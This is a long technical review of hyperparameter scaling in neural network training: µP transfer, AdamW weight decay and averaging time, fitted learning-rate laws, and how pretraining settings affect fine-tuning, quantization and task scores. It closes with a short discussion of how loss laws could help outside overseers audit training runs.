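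Plain µP transferred even though it failed the coordinate check, the usual test of a correct implementation, which measures whether signals stay the same size at every width after a few steps. Seo and colleagues attribute the transfer to Adam's rescaling, which balances updates between parts of the network with very different gradients. They tracked the ratio of one Mamba parameter's updates to those of the feedforward layers. When the width went from 128 to 512, this ratio changed by 21 per cent with AdamW and µP, about as much as it varied between repeated runs. It changed by 342 per cent with SGD, and by 436 per cent when they added the special rules to AdamW. Those rules were meant for a state that grows with the width, but Mamba's state usually has a fixed size.

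The learning rates in the main sweep were spaced about a factor of three apart. Over a fourfold range of widths, the learning rates given by exponents of −1 and −3/4 diverge by a factor of only 1.4, so the sweep was too coarse to distinguish µP's rule from one based on partial alignment. Removing weight decay changed the loss by at most 0.4 per cent, but Seo and colleagues acknowledge that those runs lasted only 2,000 steps, less than 1/(ηλ). The runs therefore don't test the explanation based on weight decay.

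They also report that transferring the learning rate did not hurt performance on Nemotron-H, a hybrid architecture from Nvidia. However, that sweep tested only the rates 1, 3 and 5 for µP, and the best was always 1, the lowest, so it could not have detected a shift toward lower rates. In the 16-layer version, the loss under µP rose from 3.344 at width 512 to 3.369 at width 1,024, where the tuned standard parametrization reached 3.356. A stable learning rate doesn't ensure that a wider network trains better, which is why Kalra and Barkeshli measure the final loss separately.

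### Finite networks as discretized infinite ones

The Discretization Hypothesis holds that real networks are coarse approximations to infinite ones. If so, fast transfer means that the approximation error is smaller for the best learning rate than for the loss. Simon and colleagues suggest that the hypothesis might extend from width and depth to the learning rate, batch size and dataset size.

Roberts and Yaida reject the strict infinite-width limit as a model of deep networks because its features don't change during training, and they calculate finite-width corrections instead. Their objection is weaker against µP's limit, where features do change, but theorists still have to explain what happens when the number of training steps grows with the width.

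A poor approximation alone would not refute the hypothesis. In the sphere example, the best learning rate for narrow networks is a poor estimate of the best rate for wide ones, but narrow networks also perform worse, as the hypothesis implies. A benefit from finite size would not refute it either if one could get the same benefit another way. For example, large steps can speed up RMSProp by lowering the sharpness, but the central flow represents this effect as an explicit penalty, which one could add to training with very small steps.

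Refuting the hypothesis would require a broad class of tasks on which narrower networks generalize better than wider ones trained on the same data, even after the experimenter retunes every setting at each width. The experimenter would also have to try, and fail, to give the wider networks the same advantage through added noise, a penalty on their weights or earlier stopping. The higher loss of the wider Nemotron-H model is far from enough, because Seo and colleagues tried only three learning rates and did not retune the other settings. The requirement that remedies fail is also open-ended, since testing a finite number of them cannot rule out that another would work. Making the hypothesis testable would require stating in advance which remedies count.

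## Weight decay, training length and fitted hyperparameter laws

The rules for width and depth don't account for the amount of data, so a developer who trains for longer or with larger batches has to adjust the learning rate η and the weight decay λ again. With AdamW, the product ηλ has a simple meaning that makes the adjustment easier to work out.

### AdamW's weights as a running average

At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ and applies Adam's update. If u stands for Adam's rescaled gradient, m/(√v + ε), a weight w changes as follows:

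w(next) = (1 − ηλ)·w − η·u = (1 − ηλ)·w + ηλ·(−u/λ)

The right-hand form is a running average of the values −u/λ, as Wang and Aitchison (2024) pointed out in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*. Each step adds a new value with weight ηλ and multiplies the weights of older values by 1 − ηλ. After k more steps, a value's weight has been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^k, which is close to e^(−ηλk). The average therefore reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps, its averaging time.

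With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, ηλ is 0.0001 and the averaging time is 10,000 steps. An update keeps 37 per cent of its original effect after 10,000 steps, 5 per cent after 30,000 and 0.005 per cent after 100,000. The random initial weights fade at the same rate, so almost nothing of them remains after a long run.

Halving η and doubling λ leaves the averaging time unchanged but halves the values −u/λ, so the weights end up about half as large. Their size may not matter, because many networks rescale their signals between layers. Wang and Aitchison prove that if multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the network's output, the course of training depends only on the averaging time and the ratio of the initial learning rate to the size of the initial weights. In this example, also halving the initial weights and doubling ε would leave the outputs unchanged at every step.

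The ratio matters less as the initial weights fade, so η should matter mainly at the start and ηλ afterwards. This would explain why Loshchilov and Hutter, who introduced AdamW, found that the best η depended strongly on λ but less on ηλ. Real networks only partly meet the proof's condition. Describing the weights as an average also ignores that each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced.

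### The averaging time as a share of the run

Ten thousand steps cover ten times as much data at a batch size of 2 million tokens as at 200,000. A run on D tokens with batch size B has D/B steps, so the averaging time as a share of the run is

τ = B/(ηλD)

This is the averaging window that had to match across model sizes before the loss curves coincided in *Scaling with Collapse*.

Wang and Aitchison expected the best window to stay the same as the dataset grows. They trained image classifiers on 80,000 to 1.28 million images, for 100 passes each. The best λ fell steeply with more data, while the best window hardly changed. They found a similar result with a 124-million-parameter GPT model trained on a quarter, half and all of a web-text dataset. If η and τ are constant, λ has to fall as 1/D.

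Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Power Lines* with about 400 language models of 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, setting η by µP. When they changed only the batch size of a 610-million-parameter model, the best window stayed the same from 63 to 2,016 sequences per batch, so the best λ grew in proportion to B. The customary λ = 0.1 was right at only one batch size for each training length. When they increased the number of tokens per parameter, D/N, the best window shrank:

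best τ ≈ 1.08 × (D/N)^(−0.53)

The table applies this formula to a model that takes 50,000 steps to reach 20 tokens per parameter, at η = 0.001.

| Tokens per parameter | Steps | Best window | Averaging time in steps | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50,000 | 22% | 11,000 | 0.089 |
| 80 | 200,000 | 11% | 22,000 | 0.046 |
| 320 | 800,000 | 5.2% | 41,000 | 0.024 |
| 1,280 | 3,200,000 | 2.5% | 80,000 | 0.013 |

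With four times as much data, the best averaging time only doubles, so it covers a smaller fraction of training. A longer average removes more gradient noise, but it also keeps older updates, made when the network was worse. That may be why the best fraction shrinks, although Bergsma and colleagues don't derive the exponent.

For language models, the two results conflict less than they seem to. Wang and Aitchison's GPT experiment covered only a fourfold range of data, over which a constant window would divide the best λ by 4 and the power law would divide it by 1.9. They tried values of λ a factor of two apart, so the two predictions differ by a single step of their search. Their image experiments covered a sixteenfold range and are better evidence for a constant window, so the best rule may depend on whether data is repeated during training.

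The power law also held for runs outside the fit, including one that used 1,000 times as much compute as the smallest runs. But all the models were trained on the same dataset with the same schedule, a linear decay to zero.

*Power Lines* recommends adjusting λ instead of η when the batch size changes. In the 610-million-parameter model, η couldn't keep growing with B because training became unstable above a certain rate. Tuning λ gave a lower loss than tuning η at six of eight batch sizes, but the gain exceeded 0.01 nats only at 4,032 and 8,064 sequences. Both are above the critical batch size, which is about 2,100 sequences for this run according to the paper's formula. At 2,016 sequences, tuning η was better by 0.012 nats. At ordinary batch sizes, λ's predictability is therefore a stronger reason to tune it than a lower loss.

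### Why longer runs need a lower learning rate

If λ stays at 0.1, the only way to lengthen the averaging time is to lower η. Combining the definition of τ with the power law gives, for a fixed model,

best η ∝ B·D^(−0.48)/λ

Shen and colleagues (2024) had fitted the same form to measured learning rates and got an exponent of −0.51, according to Bergsma and colleagues.

Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* that the best learning rate falls as a power of the training length D. A fit to runs of 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens predicted the best rate for longer runs to within 10 to 15 per cent. Reusing the rate from a shorter run gave an error of more than 250 per cent.

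Weight decay can't be the whole reason that the best learning rate falls as training gets longer. νGPT, the normalized transformer of the previous section, uses no weight decay, yet its learning rate has to fall as the number of steps to the power −1/3. In the convex bound that Schaipp and colleagues used, the best learning rate falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps. A longer run has more time to approach the minimum, so it can use a smaller learning rate, which reduces the effect of gradient noise.

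Wang and Aitchison would have expected the best η to fall as 1/D at fixed λ, but Bjorck and colleagues measured a slower fall. Wang and Aitchison suspect this happens because lowering η lengthens the averaging time but also shrinks the first updates relative to the initial weights. In *Power Lines*, the shrinking window is enough to explain the slower fall.

Width rules don't account for any of this because they are based on comparing the first few updates with the random initial weights. The model in the previous section's example was 16 times as wide and trained on 256 times as much data at the same batch size. µP divides its η by 16, but keeping the window at 22 per cent of training requires dividing ηλ by 256, so λ must also be divided by 16, from 0.1 to 0.006.

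In practice, developers also enlarge the batch. Bergsma and colleagues found that the batch size with the lowest loss grows roughly as D^0.4, whatever the model size. In the example, the batch size would grow by a factor of 9, and λ would fall only to about 0.06. Growing batch sizes may therefore be one reason 0.1 has remained a workable default.

In the experiments, the loss was lowest at a certain batch size and rose again below it. This is unexpected because the tradeoff formula by McCandlish and colleagues predicts that smaller batches always need less data. Bergsma and colleagues don't know why the loss rose, but they suggest that Adam's decay rates also need retuning at those smaller batch sizes.

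### The loss near the best settings

Finding the best learning rate takes few runs because the loss has a simple shape around it. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted a parabola in the logarithm of the learning rate:

L(η) = L_min + c·(log η − log η_best)²

They did this for models of four sizes trained on 80 to 220 billion tokens, with six or seven learning rates per model. The parabola explained more than 99.5 per cent of the variation in loss in every case. Kalra and Barkeshli explain that the loss rises sharply above the best learning rate, where training becomes unstable, and only gradually below it. Using log η matters because it makes the two sides of the curve more alike.

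Three runs determine such a parabola. If the losses at learning rates of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002 are 2.52, 2.50 and 2.51, the minimum is at 0.0011, where the loss is only 0.0004 below that of the best run. An experimenter can thus locate the optimum to within much less than the spacing between runs, if noise is small compared with these differences in loss.

The parabola also implies that the extra loss from a wrong prediction grows with the square of the error in log η. A learning rate 3.5 times too high, the error that Bjorck and colleagues got by reusing the old rate, adds about 80 times as much loss as one that is 15 per cent too high. This figure is rough because a parabola is reliable only near its minimum.

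With two settings, the parabola becomes a bowl. If the loss depends mainly on ηλ, the bowl is a long valley, and raising η while lowering λ by the same factor changes the loss little. Someone who tunes η only at λ = 0.1 finds one point on the valley floor and may mistake it for the best η in general. Wang and Aitchison cite proxy experiments by Wortsman and colleagues in which the final loss was fairly insensitive to η at fixed ηλ, and much more sensitive at fixed λ. η and ηλ therefore come closer than η and λ to being settings that can be tuned separately.

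The number of directions that matter also determines how quickly random search improves. For its loss to be within g of the lowest, a trial must lie within a distance proportional to √g of the best value in each of the d directions that matter. The chance of this is proportional to g^(d/2), so the gap left after n trials shrinks as n^(−2/d). Running ten times as many trials divides the gap by 10 if two directions matter, but only by about 3.2 if four do.

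### Formulas fitted to the best settings

Instead of deriving rules, developers can search for the best settings at several small scales and fit a formula to them. Kaplan and colleagues predicted the learning rate and batch size from the loss and the model size. The Chinese developer DeepSeek fitted both to compute in 2024. Bergsma and colleagues quote its formula for the batch size in tokens:

B = 0.292 × C^0.3271

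A model of 1 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens uses the same compute C as one of 7 billion parameters trained on 20 billion. DeepSeek's formula gives both a batch of about 2 million tokens. If the best batch size grows as D^0.4, the smaller model's batch should be about twice the larger model's. DeepSeek noticed that the best settings varied slightly between models with the same compute. Its formula still works acceptably because, over a range of modern model sizes, its values generally lie between the best and the critical batch sizes found in *Power Lines*.

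Newer laws take model size and the amount of data as separate inputs. The best known, Step Law from *Predictable Scale* (2025), covers both learning rate and batch size. The paper describes the law as data-driven and leaves a derivation from first principles to future work. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) tests it on models below 59 million parameters and treats it as complementary to µP, because µP covers changes in width at a fixed amount of data and Step Law adds the dependence on data. The 2026 paper also warns that comparing predicted and measured optima means little unless the optimizer and schedule are the same.

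Zhou and colleagues reduced the cost of such a fit. They trained 26 models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters, each for about 120 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. Because the rate never decays, every point on a loss curve counts as the end of a shorter run, and a power law in D extends the curve to longer ones. For a 4-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, this method predicted a loss of 2.066, and the measured loss was 2.070. From the parabolas they obtained

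best η ∝ N^(−0.22)·D^(−0.35)

With N in parameters and D in tokens, the printed coefficient of 38.46 gives a learning rate of 0.000037 for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 120 billion tokens. The paper lists 0.000555, fifteen times as much, so the coefficient is presumably meant for other units. The listed values do follow the exponent for N.

The next table compares the available exponents for data, with the model and batch size fixed.

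| Basis | Weight decay | Exponent of D | Learning rate divided by, for 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant window (Wang and Aitchison) | fixed λ | −1 | 10 |
| Shen and colleagues | not reported | −0.51 | 3.2 |
| Shrinking window (Bergsma and colleagues) | fixed λ | −0.48 | 3.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | λ = 0.1 | −0.35 | 2.2 |
| νGPT | none | −0.33 | 2.2 |

Apart from the constant window, these rules differ by at most a factor of 1.5 when data increases tenfold, which is a small error according to the parabola. When data increases a thousandfold, they differ by up to a factor of 3.4, which could be a large error.

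Learning-rate laws can look quite different when the batch size also changes. In the formula from *Power Lines*, the best η is proportional to B·D^(−0.48). If B grows as D^0.4, the learning rate falls only as D^(−0.08), and if B grows faster than D^0.48, the learning rate rises with more data. An exponent from a joint fit such as Step Law therefore can't replace one measured at a constant batch size, and the two can have opposite signs without contradicting each other.

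### Rules for all settings at once

Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) extended the transfer rules to width, depth, batch size and training length together. The table gives their rules for hidden weights, in the form Zhou and colleagues used with a constant batch size.

| Setting | Width × n | Depth × l | Tokens × d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | ÷ n | unchanged | ÷ √d |
| Weight decay | × n | unchanged | ÷ √d |
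| Adam's ε | ÷ n | ÷ l | × √d |
| Residual multiplier | unchanged | ÷ l | unchanged |

When width changes, the changes in η and λ cancel, so the averaging time stays the same, as Wang and Aitchison had proposed. When the number of training steps grows by a factor of d, η and λ each fall by a factor of √d. Their product falls by a factor of d, so the averaging time stays a constant fraction of the training run.

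The transfer rule agrees with the power law in *Power Lines* only if the model grows with the data. For a fixed model trained on 16 times as many tokens, the transfer rule divides ηλ by 16, whereas the power law divides it by 3.7. Rules that set all hyperparameters together therefore still depend on the unsettled question of how ηλ should scale with the number of tokens.

### Fitting compared with transfer

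Zhou and colleagues compared the fitted formula with these transfer rules at a larger scale. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. One target model had 4 billion parameters, with 530 million active per token, and the other had 12 billion, with 1.3 billion active. They trained both on 500 billion tokens. For transfer, they searched over learning rates and initial weight sizes on proxy models with 2 billion parameters, trained on about 200 billion tokens. For the fitted formula, they used the usual initialization and one learning rate for the whole network.

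At both sizes, the fitted learning rate led to better scores on multiple-choice exams in English (MMLU) and Chinese (CMMLU) given throughout training. The team then trained both 4-billion-parameter models on another 100 billion tokens of better data while lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its value.

| Method | MMLU | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted learning rate | 43.51% | 42.81% |
| Transferred settings | 42.23% | 40.58% |

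The scores after annealing are the fairer test. Before annealing, a lower learning rate has an advantage because it leaves less noise in the weights. The fit is also biased toward lower rates, since it minimizes the loss of runs that never anneal, but the fitted rate still scored better after annealing.

The result is weaker evidence against µP than the paper suggests. The targets were only 1.5 and 2 times as wide as their proxies, so the width rule made only small adjustments. The two methods also differed in initialization, weight decay and how they handled training length, and any of these could have caused the gap. The paper reports no repeated runs and doesn't test dense models, in which every parameter is active. It does show that a team that can do a few dozen medium-sized runs may get better results from a fitted formula than from a full set of transfer rules, at least when the target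 is close in size to those runs.

Zhou and colleagues also asked whether different parts of the network need different learning rates, as µP implies. They searched for the best learning rate for each part in turn at 120 billion tokens.

| Width | Attention | Experts | Output layer | Embeddings | One rate for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.00105 | 0.00076 | 0.00069 | 0.00195 | 0.00088 |
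| 512 | 0.00058 | 0.00059 | 0.00037 | 0.00200 | 0.00064 |
| 768 | 0.00038 | 0.00049 | 0.00029 | 0.00105 | 0.00056 |

Using separate learning rates for different parts of the model gained almost nothing. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the loss curves for separate rates and a single rate differed by at most 0.01 nats in the middle and late stages of training. But the best rates partly followed µP. When the width tripled, the best rate for attention fell by a factor of 2.8, close to the factor of 3 that µP predicts, and the best rate for the output layer fell by a factor of 2.4. The best rate for the experts fell by a factor of only 1.6, and the best rate for the embeddings was higher than the others at every width. Depth grew from 3 to 18 layers at the same time, so width alone may not explain these trends.

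A flat optimum would reconcile the two findings, since a single rate within a factor of two of every part's best value loses little performance. The architecture also helps reconcile them, because these models normalize the queries and keys in attention, which keeps the attention scores from growing with width. When the team removed this normalization, the scores under the standard parametrization grew with width again, as *Tensor Programs V* had described.

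## What a law of the loss leaves out

The loss measures only how well a model predicts text like its training data, so two models with the same loss may not be equally good in other ways. An experimenter who chooses a setting only because it gives the lowest loss can miss these differences. After this first stage of training, called pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Many also compress it to run on cheaper hardware. The learning rate, weight decay and length of pretraining can change the results of both steps, even when they hardly change the loss.

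A model with two weights is enough to show why. Let its output be abx and the correct output x, so that the loss is L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)² for inputs with an average square of 1. The pairs a = b = 1 and a = 4, b = ¼ give exactly the same outputs and a loss of zero. If random noise of variance s² then shifts each weight, the average loss rises to about

½s²(a² + b²)

where a² + b² is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The increase is s² for the first pair and about 8s² for the second. The loss can't distinguish the two pairs, but the second is eight times as sensitive to changes in its weights.

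The damage depends on how the weights are changed as well as on where training left them, so curvature alone doesn't determine it either. If the noise in each weight is proportional to the weight's size, the damage is s² for both pairs.

### Equal loss, different accuracy

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gave early evidence that models with the same pre-training loss can differ in accuracy on other tasks. The team generated text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until they almost reached it. Accuracy on other tasks kept rising as training continued after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Adding a training objective designed to spoil a model for the later tasks lowered its accuracy without changing its loss. Among models with equal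 loss, those with a smaller Hessian trace generally did better.

The spoiled models prove that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal usefulness, but nobody trains models that way in practice. The other two results are more relevant, although Liu and colleagues found the effects strongest at the lowest possible loss, and real language models are still far from it.

### Fine-tuning after long pretraining

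Longer pretraining can make a language model worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports this for saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, with the learning rate tuned for each checkpoint, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on instruction following and about 2 per cent lower on science questions than the one from 2.3 trillion. It did no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

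The smaller model's decline began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. No such decline appeared in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so the larger model may not have trained for long enough to show it.

The checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones were also saved at lower learning rates. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and annealed the learning rate to zero in every run. Random noise of a fixed size still damaged models more if they had trained for longer, so the final learning rate can't be the whole explanation. But these runs used cosine schedules, which stretch with the length of the run, so the longer runs also took more steps at low learning rates.

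In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute catastrophic overtraining to the decay of the learning rate. They first fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at various constant learning rates and compared them at the same fine-tuning loss. Models fine-tuned at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the original model.

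Measurements along individual steps suggest a reason. The rotation grew in proportion to the step size, while the loss fell by less and less for each further increase. Suppose that a step of size α lowers the loss by gα − ½cα², where g is the slope and c the curvature, and rotates the features by kα. The rotation for each unit of progress is then

k / (g − ½cα)

With g = c = k = 1, this is 1.1 for steps of 0.2 and 2.0 for steps of 1. The larger steps therefore rotate the features almost twice as much to reach the same loss. Since c and α appear only as a product, a more sharply curved starting point has the same effect as a larger step.

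Pretraining affects the curvature because, at the edge of stability, a lower learning rate allows a higher sharpness. Rofin and colleagues conclude that decaying the learning rate leaves the pretrained model in a sharper region, where fine-tuning erases more of what the model learned.

### Schedules with a higher loss and a better result

If decay is harmful, leaving it out should help. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tuning the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each pretrained model. At 8 billion parameters, a constant learning rate gave a loss 0.127 nats higher than the best schedule with decay. But after fine-tuning, the model trained with the constant rate averaged 1.1 points higher across three benchmarks than any of the others. At 1 billion parameters, its lead was only 0.3 points,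 smaller than the differences among the schedules with decay.

They also tested a three-stage process that included mid-training, an intermediate stage on better data. The table shows how the loss after mid-training and the score after fine-tuning differ from those of the best schedule with decay.

| Pretraining, then mid-training | Loss, 1 billion (nats) | Score, 1 billion (points) | Loss, 8 billion (nats) | Score, 8 billion (points) |
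|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, then constant | +0.062 | +0.8 | +0.102 | +1.1 |
| Constant, then decay to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Cosine decay to a tenth, then decay to zero | +0.059 | −3.7 | +0.084 | −4.1 |

At 1 billion parameters, the fully constant schedule and the one that began with cosine decay gave almost the same loss, so a loss law would treat the two models as equivalent, but their scores after fine-tuning were 4.5 points apart. At 8 billion parameters, the schedule with the lowest loss scored 2.5 points lower than the fully constant one.

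Curvature may not explain all of the 4.5 points. The cosine run entered mid-training at a tenth of the peak learning rate, so it may have learned less from the better data. It was already 3.0 points behind on a different set of tasks before fine-tuning.

Other settings have similar effects. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that stronger weight decay could make a model worse after pretraining but better after fine-tuning. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), the peak learning rate and the length of the learning-rate decay both affected how much a model forgot for a given amount of new learning. An explicit penalty on sharpness during pretraining also delayed the decline from overtraining in a 60-million-parameter model.

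### Compression and misleading cues

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, for example 3 or 4 instead of 16, which slightly changes nearly every weight. Two studies from 2024 concluded that quantization does more damage to models trained on more data. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that those studies mistook the effect of the learning-rate schedule for an effect of the amount of data.

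They quantized checkpoints of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from quantization barely changed over trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the rate fell. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model and started the learning-rate decay at several points in a run of 100 billion tokens. The damage after decay was about the same each time, even though the amount of training data differed widely.

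Models trained at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 had similar losses before quantization, but the one trained at 0.003 had a lower loss afterwards. Rounding changed the weights more in models trained at higher rates, yet raised their loss less. This suggests that flatter curvature, rather than smaller rounding errors, explains the benefit. Stronger weight decay also helped, but less than a higher learning rate did.

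Quantization can even change which training method gives the lower loss. At full precision, averaging the weights from several points of a constant-rate run gave a higher loss than annealing, but at 3 bits the averaged model had a lower loss than every annealed one. A schedule chosen with the multi-power law for its low final loss could therefore be a poor choice for a model that will run at 3 bits. The final learning rate isn't a reliable guide to how well a model withstands quantization either, because a cosine run that had a high peak rate and ended at a very low one withstood it better than a WSD run.

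The loss can also fail to show whether a network is robust to misleading cues. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) study this robustness in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. In one of their datasets, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side. The left digit determines the label, and the brighter right digit matches it in 97.5 per cent of the training images. A classifier that looks only at the right digit is therefore just 2.5 percentage points less accurate than a perfect classifier on similar images, but it is correct on only about 10 per cent of images once the two digits are independent.

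Classifiers trained at high learning rates relied more on the correct digit and kept more of their accuracy when the team removed neurons. The results were similar across several datasets, architectures and optimizers. The learning rate can change how well a classifier fits its training data, so some of the benefit may come from a better fit. The experiments used image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about language models.

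### From loss to task scores

Even with an unchanged training recipe, developers need a second law to turn a predicted loss into a predicted task score. Gadre and colleagues (2024) used

y = a·e^(cx) + b

where x is the validation loss, y is the score, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks from that work in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, followed the formula closely. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

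The choice of validation text could also reverse a comparison. On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on RedPajama, a large collection of text, seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, when the loss was measured on C4, but later when it was measured on computer code. Details of the test mattered too. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

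Accuracy on a task can jump suddenly even when the loss falls smoothly. If a model has a loss of ℓ nats per token on a ten-token answer, its chance of producing the whole answer is e^(−10ℓ). As ℓ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, this chance rises from 0.7 to 37 per cent. Scoring the probability of each token instead of the whole answer would show steady progress. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) showed that changing the metric in this way can remove some apparent jumps, but Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which other jumps remained.

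The figure of 39 per cent also somewhat understates how predictable the tasks are. It counts only tasks that closely fit one kind of formula, and some of the others improved in sudden steps. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, while another with a wider range found one. Lourie and colleagues also used data from only two projects, and they think better methods might make such laws more reliable.

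The best argument for using the loss is that several studies found that models with equal loss performed nearly equally well on tasks, even when they differed in size or amount of training data. This is compatible with the results on learning-rate schedules, because changing the size or the amount of data within one recipe may not affect the relation between loss and performance, while changing the schedule can. Loss is therefore a better guide for comparing models from one recipe than for choosing between recipes.

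### Objections to learning mechanics

A broader objection to learning mechanics is that it mostly explains facts that experimenters already know. Measurement often did come first. Hestness and colleagues measured power laws nine years before Cagnetta and colleagues predicted exponents from text, and Cohen and colleagues measured the edge of stability before anyone derived the central flow. But the stability threshold for Adam and the factor of 0.525 for extending a training run both came from calculations that experiments later agreed with.

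Critics can also argue that developers don't need the theory. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it plays little part in everyday practice. In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds Simon's research, its co-founder Josh Albrecht recalls that many practitioners have considered theory useless. Simon replies that developers used µP widely around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that large laboratories have big teams working on how hyperparameters scale. He advocates the theory and cites no document for the claim about µP.

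Published work supports a weaker claim. Bergsma and colleagues used µP to set the learning rates of hundreds of language models. DeepSeek fitted its own formulas instead. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, a fitted formula did better than transfer rules based on µP. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues describe many of the choices in large training runs as heuristic. Developers use scaling rules, but it is less clear that they need a theory to find them. In the interview, Simon counts an exponent measured from a plot as an early form of theory. Developers do use theory in that broad sense, but this doesn't answer the objection that people can find the same rules by experiment.

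Simon and colleagues reply that "local theories" of small parts of deep learning are already useful. Besides scaling laws and µP, they cite methods that use the neural tangent kernel to estimate how training examples influenced a model, and theoretically motivated optimizers such as Shampoo, SOAP and Muon. The optimizers are a modest success, since Wen and colleagues found that their advantage over a well-tuned AdamW became small in the larger models tested.

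Deriving a rule, rather than only fitting it to data, can show where it should fail. For example, the theory of gradient noise shows why the linear rule for SGD doesn't carry over to Adam. Experiments can also correct a theory, as when Kalra and Barkeshli traced nearly all of µP's practical advantage to the embedding learning rate.

These laws also don't reveal the algorithms a model has learned. The central flow can predict where the weights will go without showing how the resulting network answers a question. Simon and colleagues agree that this kind of theory is too low-level to explain meaning. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, to biology.

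They hope the physics will help the biology. It could test assumptions that interpretability researchers make, for example that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal signals. It could also explain how and when particular mechanisms form during training. Both are plausible, but the paper still lists a formal definition of a feature as an open problem.

### What an overseer could use

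Simon and colleagues argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory could identify the variables that matter for reliability, oversight and control. They also respond to the objection that AI will understand itself before people do, saying that they expect the main advances to come from people working with AI and that human oversight will benefit from a theory people can understand. These are reasonable arguments for doing the research, but they don't provide a method for auditing a trained model.

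An overseer could use a loss law to check a developer's large training run. Given the results of the developer's small runs, the overseer could predict the large run's loss from its declared model size and amount of data. If the actual loss were much lower, the developer might have used more compute than declared, found a better method or trained on the test text. A loss curve that departs from those of smaller models can also reveal a fault during training. The overseer would need access to the small runs for these checks, because the law's constants change with the training recipe.

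The law can't show whether a model has learned a particular dangerous skill. If the skill affects one token in a million and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3 nats, the average loss falls by 0.000003 nats. Repeating one of Luo and colleagues' runs with a different random seed changed the loss by about 0.001 nats, more than 300 times as much. To find such a skill, an overseer has to test for it directly and repeat the test on the fine-tuned and compressed versions that people will use.
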